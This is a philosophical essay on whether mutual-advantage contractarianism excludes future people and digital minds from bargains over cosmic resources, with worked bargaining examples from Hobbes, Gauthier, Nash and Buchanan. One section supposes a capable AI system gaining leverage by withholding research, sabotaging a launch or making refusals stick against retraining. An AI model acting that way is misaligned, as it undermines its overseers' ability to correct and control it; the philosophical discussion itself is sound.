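# Mutual-Advantage Contractarianism and the Exclusion of Future Beings from Bargains over Cosmic Resources

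## The claim that only those who can bargain have a share

Mutual-advantage contractarianism is the theory that the principles of justice are the ones that self-interested people would each gain by accepting and keeping. Philosophers developed it to explain why people who live side by side should respect one another's lives, property and promises. It also bears on whether the people alive at the AI transition may divide the cosmic endowment among themselves by agreement, a question its founders never faced. The AI transition is a possible future period in which artificial intelligence comes to do most human work and makes large-scale settlement of space feasible. The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy beyond Earth that a civilisation starting from here could reach and use.

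If space settlement goes far, most of those who ever live out there will come into existence after the agreement. These later beings, who may include digital minds running on computers as well as people, would arrive to find that everything within reach already had an owner. Mutual-advantage contractarianism seems to imply that they could not complain of injustice. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

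1. Claims of justice arise only from agreements that leave everyone who makes them better off.
2. Self-interested people have reason to make such an agreement only with those who can benefit or harm them.
3. Later beings can neither benefit nor harm the people alive at the AI transition.
4. So later beings hold no claim of justice to any part of the cosmic endowment.

The premises still allow the living to include a share for later beings in their agreement, out of affection or for any other reason. And even if later beings hold no claim of justice, it doesn't follow that the living may take everything. That inference needs the further assumption that taking everything could be wrong only if it violated someone's claim of justice.

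### Two farmers and a third

In his undergraduate thesis, *Cooperative Capital Contractarianism*, Nathan Davis (2017) imagines two neighbouring farmers, George and Selma, whose crops ripen at different times of the year. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that each can bring in 60 sacks alone, but would end up with 80 if they worked both harvests together. The disagreement point is what each ends up with if bargaining fails, which is 60 sacks apiece. The cooperative surplus is what they gain together by agreeing, which is 40 sacks. A party is someone whose agreement the others have a self-interested reason to seek. George and Selma are both parties because each needs the other to get the extra 20 sacks.

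Davis then gives George a stockpile of weapons. George can now demand that Selma help with his harvest in return for leaving her with her own crop and her life. A disagreement point includes the losses that others can inflict, so hers has fallen from 60 sacks to none, and she may also lose her life. Compared with that, she gains by accepting, so the bargain is still mutually advantageous in the bare sense. Much therefore depends on whether threats may count in setting the disagreement point.

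A woman will farm the same valley a century later. George and Selma's plan may exhaust the soil, and she would object if she could. But she cannot help with the harvest or burn down a barn. Neither farmer has a self-interested reason to seek her agreement, so she is not a party, and by premises 1 and 2 she has no claim against them. Later beings seem to be in the same position with respect to the cosmic endowment.

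### Hobbes on power and promises

The link between justice and power goes back at least to Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon describes justice as a compromise among people too weak to do wrong with impunity. The modern version begins with Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal. One person may be stronger or cleverer than another, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining forces with others in the same danger. Nobody is therefore safe enough to demand a benefit that others cannot demand too. When two such people want the same thing and cannot both have it, each has reason to strike first. Hobbes called the result a war of every man against every man. A known readiness to fight is enough for such a war, because people will not plant or build what a stranger may carry off.

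Hobbes held that nothing is unjust in this condition. There is no property either, and a thing belongs to whoever can get it, for as long as he can keep it. Star systems beyond the reach of any common authority would be in much the same state before an agreement. Under Hobbes's second law of nature, a person should give up his right to all things when others are willing to do the same, and should keep only as much liberty against them as he would allow them against himself. If the others refuse, he has no reason to give up his right, since he would only make himself their prey.

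Hobbes distinguished a contract, in which people transfer rights to each other, from a free gift, in which the transfer runs one way. A person who performs his side of a contract merits the return, in Hobbes's words, "by vertue of my own power, and the Contractors need". The recipient of a gift depends on the giver's kindness and has no ground for demanding that the giver part with anything. The living may give later beings a galaxy, but if premise 3 is true, later beings can merit nothing by contract, because they have no power over the living and the living have no need of them.

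Bargainers also need a reason to keep their word. Many agreements are covenants, in which one side performs first and trusts the other to follow. Once George has helped with Selma's harvest, she may see no reason to help with his. Hobbes raised this doubt through a character he called the Foole, who holds that breaking a covenant is reasonable whenever it benefits the person who breaks it. In chapter 15 Hobbes replied that a society would only by mistake accept someone who breaks his covenants and thinks it reasonable, and that nobody can sensibly stake his safety on other people's mistakes. He did not think this reasoning was enough to make people keep their covenants. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words," he wrote, and so people need a common power whose punishments outweigh the gains from breaking them.

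Exclusion and punishment both work as deterrents because someone can retaliate, whether other people or a sovereign. Neither gives the living a reason to restrain themselves towards beings who will arrive after they are gone. A sovereign could punish people for wasting what later beings will need, but only if the living had first set it up to do so.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume added an account of when rules of justice are useful. If goods were unlimited, or if people cared for strangers as much as for themselves, nobody would need rules of property. In a desperate famine the rules would do no good, and people would drop them. Hume thought justice is useful only between these extremes, and that it also requires some ability to make others feel one's resentment. John Rawls, the American political philosopher who revived social contract theory in 1971,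 called such conditions the circumstances of justice, which include moderate scarcity and rough equality of power.

The size of the cosmic endowment does not seem to rule out scarcity, or injustice in how resources are divided. The endowment is finite, and some people will have aims that grow with the resources they get, such as creating as many happy lives as possible. Two people with such aims could come into conflict even over a galaxy.

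### Gauthier's attempt to derive morality from rational choice

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier gave the tradition its fullest modern statement in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that moral principles are principles of rational choice. In his view, a person who reasons well about how to get what they want, among others doing the same, will come to accept moral limits.

Gauthier (1983) set out the problem with two small cases in *The Incompleat Egoist*, a lecture he gave while finishing the book. In one, two players each show heads or tails. If both show heads, each receives $2. If both show tails, each receives $1. If they differ, the player who showed tails wins $3 and the other loses $3. Each player does better with tails whatever the other does, so two players who maximise their own winnings get $1 each when they could have had $2 each. This is a version of the Prisoner's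 Dilemma, the standard example in game theory of individually sensible choices that leave everyone worse off.

In the other case, each of ten people may pay $5 for one unit of a public good, and each unit is worth $1 to every one of them. If all pay, everyone comes out $5 ahead. But a person who pays gets back only $1 from his own $5, so paying leaves him $4 worse off than not paying, however many others pay. A self-interested person will therefore not pay, and if all ten reason this way, they get nothing. Gauthier thought pollution, tax evasion and much else in social life had this structure.

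Hobbes relied on a sovereign to enforce agreements. Gauthier pointed out that enforcement has its own costs, and he looked for a remedy in the chooser's disposition instead. A straightforward maximiser makes whatever move gains the most each time. Gauthier's constrained maximiser keeps to a beneficial agreement, provided that he expects the others to keep to it too. People who have this disposition and can recognise it in one another get the $2, while people known to lack it get the $1. So even an egoist has a reason to become someone who keeps agreements, including when cheating would gain more. In a 1967 paper Gauthier had called it paradoxical to think that considerations of advantage could justify accepting a real disadvantage, but in the lecture he said he had been wrong.

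Much of the argument's appeal is that, if it succeeds, it answers the question "why be moral?" without assuming that anyone is already moral. As Margaret Moore explains in her discussion of Gauthier, self-interest is an unproblematic motive, so if moral rules further our interests, it is easy to see why we should follow them. The answer also depends on neither religion nor a shared ideal of the good life, which would matter in dividing the galaxies among several billion people who share neither. It also protects people whose good nature others exploit. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry *Contractarianism* quotes Gauthier's warning that fellow-feeling becomes a source of exploitation when it leads people to accept practices that would otherwise disadvantage them.

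The theory has well-known weaknesses. Jean Hampton argued against Hobbes that whatever kept people from cooperating before the contract should also keep them from complying after it, and the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* notes that Gauthier faces the same difficulty. His solution was constrained maximisation, which many commentators doubt. Michael Moehler objects that it builds morality into the account of rationality from which morality was supposed to come. In 2013 Gauthier himself stopped treating the problem as a bargain between maximisers and described the parties as rational cooperators who do not pass up available joint gains. The discussion of starting points covers his rule for dividing those gains and his limit on what people may bring to the agreement.

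These disputes make little difference, though, to whether later beings are included. Hampton's objection concerns whether the parties would keep their agreement, not who the parties are. A reader who finds Gauthier's egoist unconvincing and returns to Hobbes's view that a sovereign must enforce agreements will find that later beings are excluded there too. The 2013 revision does not obviously help them either, since it still measures what each party gains from cooperation, and later beings seem to have no cooperation to offer the living.

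### The contractualist alternative

Contractualism is the rival view that principles must be justifiable to each person affected, whatever that person's power. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* traces it to Kant and contractarianism to Hobbes. Rawls asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, social position or plans for life, partly to block outcomes that reward people for the threats they can make. Gauthier's bargainers know all these things about themselves. T. M. Scanlon, the other leading contractualist, asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject, given a shared wish to live on terms that everyone can accept. Rawls drew on self-interest as well as fairness, and Philip Cook, in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion* (2015), thinks that either label could fit him. Cook also finds an exclusion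 problem in contractualism, because young children and some people with disabilities cannot reason and agree in the way that contractualists usually require. Later beings do not in general have that problem, since most of them could presumably reason as well as we can. They lack power over people who will have died before they arrive, but contractualists do not require it.

A convinced contractualist can therefore reject premise 1 without examining the rest of the argument. But the people who would divide the endowment may not be contractualists, and some may respond only to their own advantage, so it matters whether the argument works even for them.

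### Having no claim and not mattering

Someone who lacks a claim of justice may still matter morally. Cook argues that an agreement can be narrower in scope than our moral concern for others. We can have strong reasons to spare an animal pain even if it is not party to any agreement. If the living took every reachable galaxy and used them up on something trivial, a defender of premises 1 to 3 could agree that this was callous and a terrible waste, but would deny that it was unjust to the beings who would have lived there.

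Concern of this kind can even create obligations indirectly. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes Bob, who will make a contract with Jane only if she agrees to treat his dog Rosko as having moral standing of his own. If Jane accepts, she has duties to Rosko, although Rosko has never bargained with anyone. Parents who care about their descendants could insist on similar terms before agreeing to a division of the galaxies. But this arrangement protects only those the parties care about. Bob might care about dogs but not pigs, and someone who cares a great deal about grandchildren may care very little about a digital mind in another galaxy a million years from now.

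The distinction matters in practice because only a being with a claim can object in its own name to a share that is too small. A being without one has to hope that somebody else objects. Cook regards this dependence as itself a form of exclusion, since the being's standing derives entirely from the consideration of others.

Gauthier's position is also harsher than the distinction makes it sound. Premise 1 concerns justice alone, but Gauthier held that moral theory as a whole is part of the theory of rational choice. On that view, outsiders can rely only on whatever sympathy people happen to feel, and no moral principle obliges anyone to feel it. Critics object that this clashes with our convictions about the weak, but Gauthier, as Cook reports, answers that those convictions may be at fault. *David Gauthiers kontraktualistische Moralbegründung*, a critique of the theory, traces the dispute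 to a deeper one about practical reason. If reasons for action come only from an agent's own aims, we may have to accept some of these unwelcome results. But premise 1 loses much of its support if there are other reasons, such as the fact that somebody would suffer.

### The order of the tests

If premise 1 is true, whether later beings are excluded still depends on several questions. The first is who can be a party, because premise 2 leaves open which kinds of benefit and harm count. The next two are where the parties start bargaining from and how they split the surplus. Premise 3 also needs checking against the fact that generations overlap, so people born after an agreement will share the world for decades with people who made it.

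Some of the living may have little leverage, meaning the ability to withhold something another party needs or to make that party worse off. Some of the minds taking part in the bargain may agree only because their makers designed them to want what the makers wanted. Even if the bargain is fair and the parties are genuine, it is unclear what authority the living have to bind their successors, and whether taking exclusive and lasting control of a galaxy differs in kind from influencing what happens there. Earlier divisions of unclaimed territory provide some evidence on how such bargains turn out. A published proposal to give every living person a share of the galaxies provides a concrete case for applying the tests together.

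## Deciding who can be a party to the bargain

A division of the cosmic endowment would affect rival states, infants, animals, AI systems and people not yet born. On the mutual-advantage view, only some of them can be parties to the bargain. A being is excluded if it could neither add to the cooperative surplus nor make others worse off by refusing to cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is because each party has to benefit from including all the others, and nobody benefits from including a being that contributes nothing and cannot disrupt what the rest are doing.

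Modern contractarians ask what rational individuals *would* agree to, and as Eggers (2017) points out in *Applied ethics*, we can ask that about beings who will never agree to anything. So being unable to sign a contract doesn't by itself exclude infants and animals. Whether a being can be a party depends on whether others would have a reason to make terms with it. The German contractarian Peter Stemmer, whose work Eggers discusses, sets three conditions. The being must have interests, reason (it can control its behaviour and keep to the terms) and power (it can do things that others want to secure or prevent).

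Eggers thinks that power almost entirely determines who can be a party to the bargain. A being that cannot control its behaviour has nothing dependable to offer, so a lack of reason is in effect a lack of power. The parties also don't need to share interests, although Stemmer sometimes suggests they do. A neighbour who grows pears but prefers cherries can make a worthwhile deal with one who grows cherries but prefers pears, because their tastes differ.

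### Six candidates

A rival state easily qualifies as a party to the bargain. It could share the cost of a joint settlement programme, launch its own probes or shoot down someone else's. It doesn't have to be as strong as the other parties, since a much weaker state with a few nuclear weapons can still do serious harm if it refuses to agree.

An infant has nothing to trade and cannot carry out a threat. According to Eggers, Hobbes accepted that a mother is therefore naturally at liberty to nourish a newborn or abandon it, although he thought a sensible sovereign would probably forbid parents to harm their children, because a commonwealth needs future citizens. Stemmer also finds some self-interested reason to protect children, since everyone wants a next generation that can take over the older one's duties, but he doesn't think this supports a general ban on hurting or killing them. The AI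 transition could remove even this reason, because people whose machines do most of the work need successors much less.

The test also excludes severely disabled people who will never be able to work or trade. Hobbes left it to the sovereign to decide by law whether a child born with severe deformities counted as human. Gauthier wrote in *Morals by Agreement*, in a sentence that Eggers quotes, that animals, the unborn and the congenitally "handicapped and defective" "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". That wording is far too broad, since most disabled people work and trade like anyone else.

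Animals don't qualify because, as Hobbes argued, they can't match people who join forces, even though a lion or a bear may be stronger than one man. Eggers thinks some domestic animals might still qualify. A horse treats a kind owner better than a cruel one, so the owner gains by being kind, and one could describe the relationship as a bargain. Gauthier disagreed. Even if Eggers is right, the argument doesn't extend to factory farms, because a farmer can take eggs or meat without the animal's cooperation.

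A person born in 200 years will be able to reason, keep promises and resent a bad deal as well as anyone alive today. She meets Stemmer's conditions on interests and reason, and fails only the condition on power. Gauthier's "unborn" could mean fetuses, future people or both, but Stemmer explicitly excludes future generations. She has little if any power over people alive today. Many of them want others to continue their work or respect their names after they die, and she could refuse, but they cannot negotiate with her about it and probably value her respect far less than a share of a galaxy. People a thousand generations away are unlikely to have heard of anyone now living, so they lack even the power to refuse these wishes.

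A capable AI system is harder to place. If it can do valuable research and withhold it, or sabotage a launch, it passes on both questions. It doesn't need to be conscious. It needs aims that others can help or hinder, and enough control over its conduct to keep a bargain. But if its operator can simply retrain it whenever it refuses, the operator has no more need of its agreement than a farmer has of a hen's. So the system must be able to make a refusal stick, as well as being useful. (A developer could also design a system that never wants to refuse, which raises the separate problem of engineered consent.)

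### Hume's powerless creatures

Rationality alone does not make a creature a party to the bargain. In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry*, Hume traced justice entirely to its usefulness to society. He then imagined a rational species living among us that is so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us, or make us feel its resentment however badly we provoked it. Hume thought that our humanity would require us to treat these creatures gently, but that we would be under no restraint of justice towards them and they could own only what we let them keep.

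He thought this was plainly our position with regard to animals. Later beings fit the description better, because they will be rational but still unable to make the living feel their resentment. They will be weak only because they arrive later, and many may be much cleverer and stronger than we are.

Hume also saw that powerful people can easily misuse such an example. He remarked that Europeans' superiority had tempted them to think of Native Americans in this way, and to abandon every restraint of justice and even of humanity. People who stand to gain from concluding that others are powerless are poor judges of whether that is true.

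### The exclusion objection

Most people who hear these verdicts conclude that the theory has gone wrong. They would say that a parent who abandons an infant, or someone who robs a severely disabled adult, treats the victim unjustly, not just unkindly. If mutual-advantage contractarianism implies that neither victim has a claim of justice, it is either false or a theory of something other than justice. Eggers observes that many people regard protecting the weak against the strong as one of the main functions of morality, and a theory that ties claims to power seems unable to do this.

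Gauthier responded by doubting the convictions rather than the theory. Cook defends him by adding that our conduct often fits the theory better than our professed beliefs do, since we readily avoid the reality of poverty and neglect severely disabled people. This may show that Gauthier was honest about how people behave, but it is weak evidence about justice, because people often act unjustly.

Allen Buchanan developed the objection in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990). Theories of justice as reciprocity base people's claims on their ability to contribute, while subject-centred theories base them on people's own features, such as their needs. Buchanan argued that a person's ability to contribute depends on the scheme of cooperation that their society adopts. For example, someone who cannot read may be a full contributor in a farming village but a dependant in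 an office economy. Whoever chooses the scheme therefore helps to decide who can contribute, and a theory that gives claims only to contributors has trouble explaining how that choice could wrong anyone.

The date of the bargain also affects who can be a party. People born in 200 years cannot be parties if the living divide the endowment now, but they would be parties with as much leverage as anyone else if the living waited 200 years. The membership test does not specify when to hold the bargain, so the people who are able to divide everything first can determine who the parties are by doing so.

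The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names two other critics, Eva Feder Kittay and Martha Nussbaum, and adds the global poor to those the test may exclude. Kittay's *Love's Labor* (1999) starts from the fact that everyone begins life in someone else's care. Caregivers make everyone else's cooperation possible, and they often have less freedom to bargain for themselves as a result. Nussbaum argued in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that social contract theories treat who designs the principles and whom the principles are for as one question. Only people who can negotiate can design the principles, but it doesn't follow that the principles should protect only them.

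Nussbaum's distinction seems to suit future beings well. Nobody expects them to attend the negotiations, and their absence is no obvious reason to ignore their interests. But Gauthier would reply that she has assumed what he was trying to derive. Telling an egoist that principles ought to protect people who can do nothing for him gives him no reason to accept those principles.

### Relying on benevolence

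A contractarian can accept the verdicts and hope that kindness will protect those the bargain excludes. This hope is reasonable for infants, since most parents love their children and most strangers will help a crying baby. It is less reasonable for people a thousand generations away, who will live roughly 25,000 years from now and whom nobody alive today can expect to meet.

Kindness might still be enough if it required people to give up very little. A person who wants a long and comfortable life can use only a tiny part of a galaxy, and she may be glad to leave the rest to others. But someone whose aims grow with his resources would regard every star he gave up as a real loss. He is also more likely to press for a large share, so the people with the most resources would tend to be the least willing to share them.

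### Speaking for the absent

Another reply is that the parties can bargain for beings they care about, as Bob did for his dog. G. R. Grice argued this in *The Grounds of Moral Judgement* (1967). As Eggers explains, Grice conceded that children under ten have too little bargaining power to have fundamental rights of their own, but he argued that adults who care about children will insist on rules that protect them. In 1971, Rawls similarly suggested treating the parties to his agreement as heads of families who care about at least their nearest descendants. Christopher Morris added a sanction, which Cook describes. People who care about the incapable refuse to cooperate with anyone who denies that the incapable have moral standing, and this refusal gives the incapable a secondary standing.

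Stemmer doubted this would work. He thought only interests shared by every party could shape the rules because, for example, a party who does not care about animals has no reason to give up any liberty for their sake. Eggers replies that people trade across different interests all the time.

George and Selma, who each get 60 sacks working alone and 80 working together, illustrate his point. Suppose Selma cares about the woman who will farm their exhausted soil a century later, and George doesn't. Selma proposes a rule for resting the soil that reduces each of their harvests by 5 sacks. George still gains by accepting, because 75 sacks is better than 60. If the rule took 25 sacks from him, he would refuse. He gains 20 sacks by working with Selma, so the most she can get him to give up for the woman's sake is a little under 20.

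George may also test Selma's threat by refusing even the undemanding rule. She then has to choose between farming alone for 60 sacks and joining the damaging plan for 80, so her threat is credible only if she values the woman's soil at more than 20 sacks. Cook makes this point about Morris, arguing that people who refuse to deal with the inconsiderate need a powerful altruism because they lose by refusing. Eggers is more optimistic about large groups. If the indifferent are few enough, the people who care can make an agreement among themselves and become strong enough to enforce it.

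Bargaining by people who care about future beings may help those beings more than benevolence alone. Dividing cosmic resources peacefully would produce an enormous surplus, so even indifferent parties could make large concessions and still gain. A minority with a strong concern for future beings might therefore secure good terms for them.

Ordinary family feeling will not supply that concern for people a thousand generations away. Suppose each person gives her child's welfare half the weight of her own, and the child does the same for the grandchild. After ten generations the weight is below one part in a thousand, and after a thousand it is effectively zero. Rawls could answer that each generation has to look after only the next one or two. That may work for a farm, which each generation can repair if its parents neglected it, but it doesn't work for a galaxy that the first generation has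 permanently given away. Someone whose concern for future people is impartial, and so does not fade with distance, could speak for them better. But nobody knows how many such people will take part, or how hard they will bargain.

Gauthier deliberately left affection out of his parties' motives, partly because sceptics doubt that people have genuinely altruistic desires. Cook objects that adding moral concern for outsiders before the bargain starts is ad hoc and makes mutual advantage look like a more selfish version of contractualism. Eggers, by contrast, thinks the harsh verdicts follow from a narrow conception of self-interest, which contractarians are free to give up. A point by Donald Hubin, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, favours Eggers: real people care about others, and they may not keep to a bargain designed for people who don't.

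### Conventions that protect the vulnerable

Peter Vanderschraaf argues in *Justice as Mutual Advantage and the Vulnerable* (2011) that mutual advantage never required each person to contribute in order to benefit. As Cook summarises the reasoning, almost everyone is productive at some times and dependent at others, so self-interested people can support a convention of helping those who are dependent, even if the recipients give nothing in return at the time. Anyone who is able to help but refuses loses the right to be helped. A person who will never be productive can benefit from this convention too, because the providers enforce it on one another.

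Shane Courtland reaches a similar conclusion from the need for trust. As Eggers presents the argument, strong individuals need partners with dependable social dispositions, and they will shun someone who shows none towards the weak. Eggers notes that the argument relies on disputed claims, including that it is more rational to have a good disposition than to fake one.

The living could adopt a convention of this kind for people a thousand generations away. Anyone who seized more than an agreed part of the endowment would lose everyone else's cooperation, and later beings would not have to do anything themselves. But a convention that ignored later beings could be just as stable, and self-interest gives the living little reason to prefer the one that protects them. People support help for the sick partly because they may fall ill themselves, but they will never belong to a distant generation.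 Courtland's argument is also much weaker here, because few people would refuse to do business with a neighbour for failing to plan 25,000 years ahead.

The punishment would also have to remain possible. Exclusion deters someone who still needs his neighbours, but a settler who has left with everything he wants may not need them again. Cook's own objection is that dropping the requirement to contribute leaves the scope of justice without a limit. If a being can benefit without ever contributing, something other than mutual advantage must determine which beings the convention covers.

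### AI systems and the need for cooperation

Future people cannot acquire leverage before the bargain takes place, but AI systems might. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein base a case for AI rights on human self-interest rather than AI welfare. They model humans and a capable AI with conflicting goals as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each is tempted to disable the other. A right not to suffer needless harm would do little to change this. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages would do more, because each side could then expect a long series of small, profitable trades. An attack would end the trades, so both sides could do better by not attacking.

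If this is right, humans have a selfish reason to make some AI systems parties to the bargain. They have no such reason to include a child born in 200 years, who cannot attack them or sell them anything. The same is true of future digital minds. One created a century after the agreement would be as powerless to affect it as a human born on the same day. But an AI system already running when the parties met could bargain for a share, and might still exist a thousand generations later to enjoy it.

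The peace that Salib and Goldstein describe also depends on each side having something that the other wants. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) ask whether the circumstances of justice would hold between humans and AI systems. Rawls assumed that people are roughly equal in power, and they attribute this equality to the human body. A person can be in only one place at a time, is easy to hurt and eventually dies. Even an AI system with only ordinary human abilities might last indefinitely and easily make as many copies of itself as the available computing power allows.

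Scarcity would also be different, because AI systems would need energy and computing hardware rather than food and shelter. Data centres still draw on resources that humans use, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are not sure that this is enough to make the two groups depend on each other. Their deeper worry is that AI systems might be able to cooperate with humans but have no need to. They recall Aristotle's remark that gods do not need to live in the city, and leave open whether the same could be true of artificial persons.

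Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not conclude that either side would then lack claims. They follow Rawls in treating someone as a person, for political purposes, if they have a sense of justice and can form and pursue their own idea of a good life. They think an AI system could have both capacities without being conscious, although they believe no current system has both. Differences in power and way of life would affect what an artificial person could claim, but not whether it had claims. This standard does not favour AI systems over later beings, since people a thousand generations away will presumably have both capacities too.

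A mutual-advantage theorist cannot avoid the problem this way. If humans keep full control of AI systems, those systems may be in the position of Hume's powerless creatures, but humans will be in that position if AI systems come to have no need of them and nothing to fear from them. Someone who used the membership test to leave later beings with nothing could not then complain of injustice if AI systems did the same to him.

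## Fixing the starting point and dividing the gains

A being that qualifies as a party to the bargain may still receive very little. Its share depends on the starting point, which is what each party would have without an agreement, and on the rule for dividing the gains from agreement. Changing the starting point can shift a large part of the total from one party to another, even if together they can produce only as much as before.

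### Computing a split

Suppose A and B can produce 100 units together, and each values every unit equally. If each worked as though the other did not exist, A would have 30 and B would have 10. These figures are the no-interaction baseline. They add up to 40, so the cooperative surplus is 60.

Gauthier's rule for dividing the surplus, minimax relative concession, also uses each party's maximum claim, which is the most that party could ask for without leaving the other worse off than with no agreement. B would turn down anything below 10, so A can claim at most 90. A would turn down anything below 30, so B can claim at most 70. The claims add up to 160, but there are only 100 units, so at least one party must accept less than its maximum claim.

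A party's relative concession is the fraction of its possible gain that it gives up:

relative concession = (maximum claim − share received) / (maximum claim − baseline)

Concessions range from 0, for someone who gets their whole claim, to 1, for someone who gets only their baseline. If A took 80 units and left B with 20, A would concede 10/60, or about 0.17, and B would concede 50/60, or about 0.83. If they took 50 each, A would concede about 0.67 and B about 0.33. The rule selects the division that makes the largest concession as small as possible. Here A gets 60 and B gets 40, since (90 − 60)/60 and (70 − 40)/60 both equal one half. Any other division of the 100 units would make one of them concede more than half.

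According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reasoning behind the rule is that each bargainer wants as much as she can get but also wants an agreement that the others will accept and keep. She will therefore settle if her concession looks reasonable next to theirs. Gauthier compared fractions rather than amounts because fractions don't require a common scale of welfare. If we measured B's gains in units a tenth of the size, the top and bottom of her fraction would both grow tenfold, leaving the fraction unchanged.

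A's baseline already credits him with what he can make alone. Neither A nor B could produce any of the surplus without the other, so it is hard to see why making three times as much as B on his own should entitle A to three quarters of it, or 45 units instead of 30.

### Rival rules

John Nash proposed the best-known alternative in 1950. His solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over their baselines. In the example, gains of 30 and 30 have a product of 900, while gains of 40 and 20 have one of 800, so Nash's solution is also 60 and 40. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed that each party should get the same fraction of its largest possible gain. A relative concession is one minus that fraction, so with two parties Gauthier's rule always selects the same division as theirs. With three or more, equal fractions can leave some gains unused, and Gauthier's rule may then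 let some parties concede less than others.

Nash's solution and Gauthier's rule differ when one party wants less. Suppose B has no use for more than 40 units. Nash assumed that removing options nobody would have chosen should not affect the outcome, so his solution is still 60 and 40. Under Gauthier's rule, B's maximum claim falls from 70 to 40, and the division becomes 70 and 30, with each party conceding a third of its possible gain. B gets 10 fewer units because she has no use for more than 40.

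This could matter for the cosmic endowment, since many people have modest wants and a few have aims that grow with their resources. But people with very modest wants lose little. If B had no use for more than 12 units, Gauthier's rule would still give her about 11.9.

Some philosophers doubt that bargaining theory is the right tool. In *Rational cooperation*, McClennen argues that the standard theory, which combines the work of Nash and the economist John Harsanyi, relies too heavily on how people behave when they are not cooperating. He would choose the most egalitarian outcome among those that waste nothing. If that means equal totals, A and B would get 50 units each.

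Gauthier's 2013 revision also restated the rule. He now defined each party's potential gain as the difference between its cooperative minimum, which includes none of the benefits of cooperation, and its cooperative maximum, which includes all of them. A's potential gain is 60 units. With a share of 60, his actual gain is 30, so his proportionate gain is one half. The principle of maximin proportionate gain selects the outcome that makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. Since a proportionate gain is one minus a relative concession, the division is still 60 and 40.

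Moehler (2016), in *Orthodox rational choice contractarianism*, treats this as a new name for the old principle and agrees with Gauthier that orthodox rational choice theory cannot justify it. Self-interested people may therefore have good reason to reach some agreement but no special reason to choose 60 and 40.

### How threats change the result

Now suppose A can force B to work for him. If they fail to agree, he gets 50 units and she gets nothing. They can still produce 100 units if they agree, because he would no longer have to pay guards and she would no longer work as slowly as she dared. The surplus is now 50, A can claim at most 100 and B at most 50, and the rule gives A 75 units and B 25. Each of them still concedes exactly half, although B has lost 15 units.

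When the parties value units alike, as here, each gets its baseline plus half the surplus. A's share is then:

A's share = (100 + A's baseline − B's baseline) / 2

So A gains half a unit for every unit he adds to his own baseline or removes from B's. Coercion raises his baseline by 20 units, which gains him 10, and lowers hers by 10, which gains him 5.

The formula also implies that A can gain from being able to destroy what B has. Suppose he cannot make B work but could burn her crop, losing 5 units himself. Disagreement would leave him with 25 and her with nothing, and the rule would give him 62.5 and her 37.5. A threat improves a party's share whenever carrying it out would take more from the other side than from the party making it.

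| If A and B do not agree | A's baseline | B's baseline | Surplus | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each works as if alone | 30 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| A burns B's crop | 25 | 0 | 75 | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| A forces B to work | 50 | 0 | 50 | 75 | 25 |

### Buchanan and the natural distribution

The American economist James Buchanan thought bargaining had to start from what people would have without law. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he imagined two people who both want a scarce good and recognise no property. Each puts effort into seizing and defending it until the extra gain is no longer worth the extra effort. Buchanan called the result the natural distribution. Nobody owns anything in it, but each person knows roughly what to expect without an agreement and can compare any offer with that.

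Such people first agree to a kind of disarmament. Both gain by spending less on attack and defence, however unequal they are. Buchanan did not expect them to be equal, and he accepted that if one person could kill or enslave another, the first contract might resemble slavery. The weaker person would agree to work for the stronger in return for keeping a little more than bare subsistence.

Buchanan's approach doesn't always favour the productive. If B lived better by stealing from A than by working, she would reject a rule that everyone keeps what they make, and A might have to give her some goods before she accepted it. Buchanan therefore saw Locke's idea that people own the product of their labour as just one possible settlement among many.

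Harsanyi used a slightly different starting point, the threat point, which counts what the parties could threaten to do as well as what they would do anyway. If A gains nothing from burning B's crop, he has no reason to do it in ordinary fighting, so the natural distribution leaves it out. The threat point includes it because A could still threaten to do it in a negotiation.

### Gauthier's proviso

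In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) rejected both starting points. He held that the parties may bring to the bargain only what they could have without taking advantage of one another. This is his version of the Lockean proviso, which forbids bettering one's own position by worsening another's. He adapted it from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke, who required anyone taking from the common stock to leave "enough, and as good" for others.

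Gauthier judged whether A worsens B's position by comparing it with what B could expect if A were absent. A violates the proviso if he pushes B into a river to take her tools, but not if she falls in and he walks past, since she would have drowned without him too. The proviso therefore forbids people from gaining by harming others but does not require them to help. In the example, it rules out the coerced figures and restores the baseline of 30 and 10. It also restores Selma's 60 sacks, because George may not use his weapons to improve his terms.

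The proviso can also apply to past conduct. *Providing for Rights* describes the starting point in *Morals by Agreement* as the situation that would exist if the bargainers had never violated each other's rights. Without this correction, earlier predation could make it rational to accept an agreement that hardly anyone would call just. Suppose A stole 10 of his 30 units from B. The corrected baseline would be 20 each, and the rule would give them 50 each.

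### The masters and the slaves

Gauthier wanted to derive morality from agreement, so he could not start from the claim that coercion is wrong. He argued instead that agreements made under coercion do not last. He imagined a society of masters and slaves in which the masters spend heavily on guards and whips. Both groups would gain if the slaves promised to keep working and the masters gave up coercion. On Buchanan's view, this gives both groups good reason to agree. But once the guards have gone, the former slaves no longer face the threat that made the terms worth accepting.

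The same thing happens to A and B. She accepts 25 units because the alternative is nothing. Once he has dismissed his guards, she could get 10 on her own, and a new bargain from that starting point would give her 40. *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), a blog post on the book, quotes Gauthier on someone whose goods another person has seized before proposing a deal: "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply." Gauthier thought that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable and to depend on ideology, entrenched history and differences in technology.

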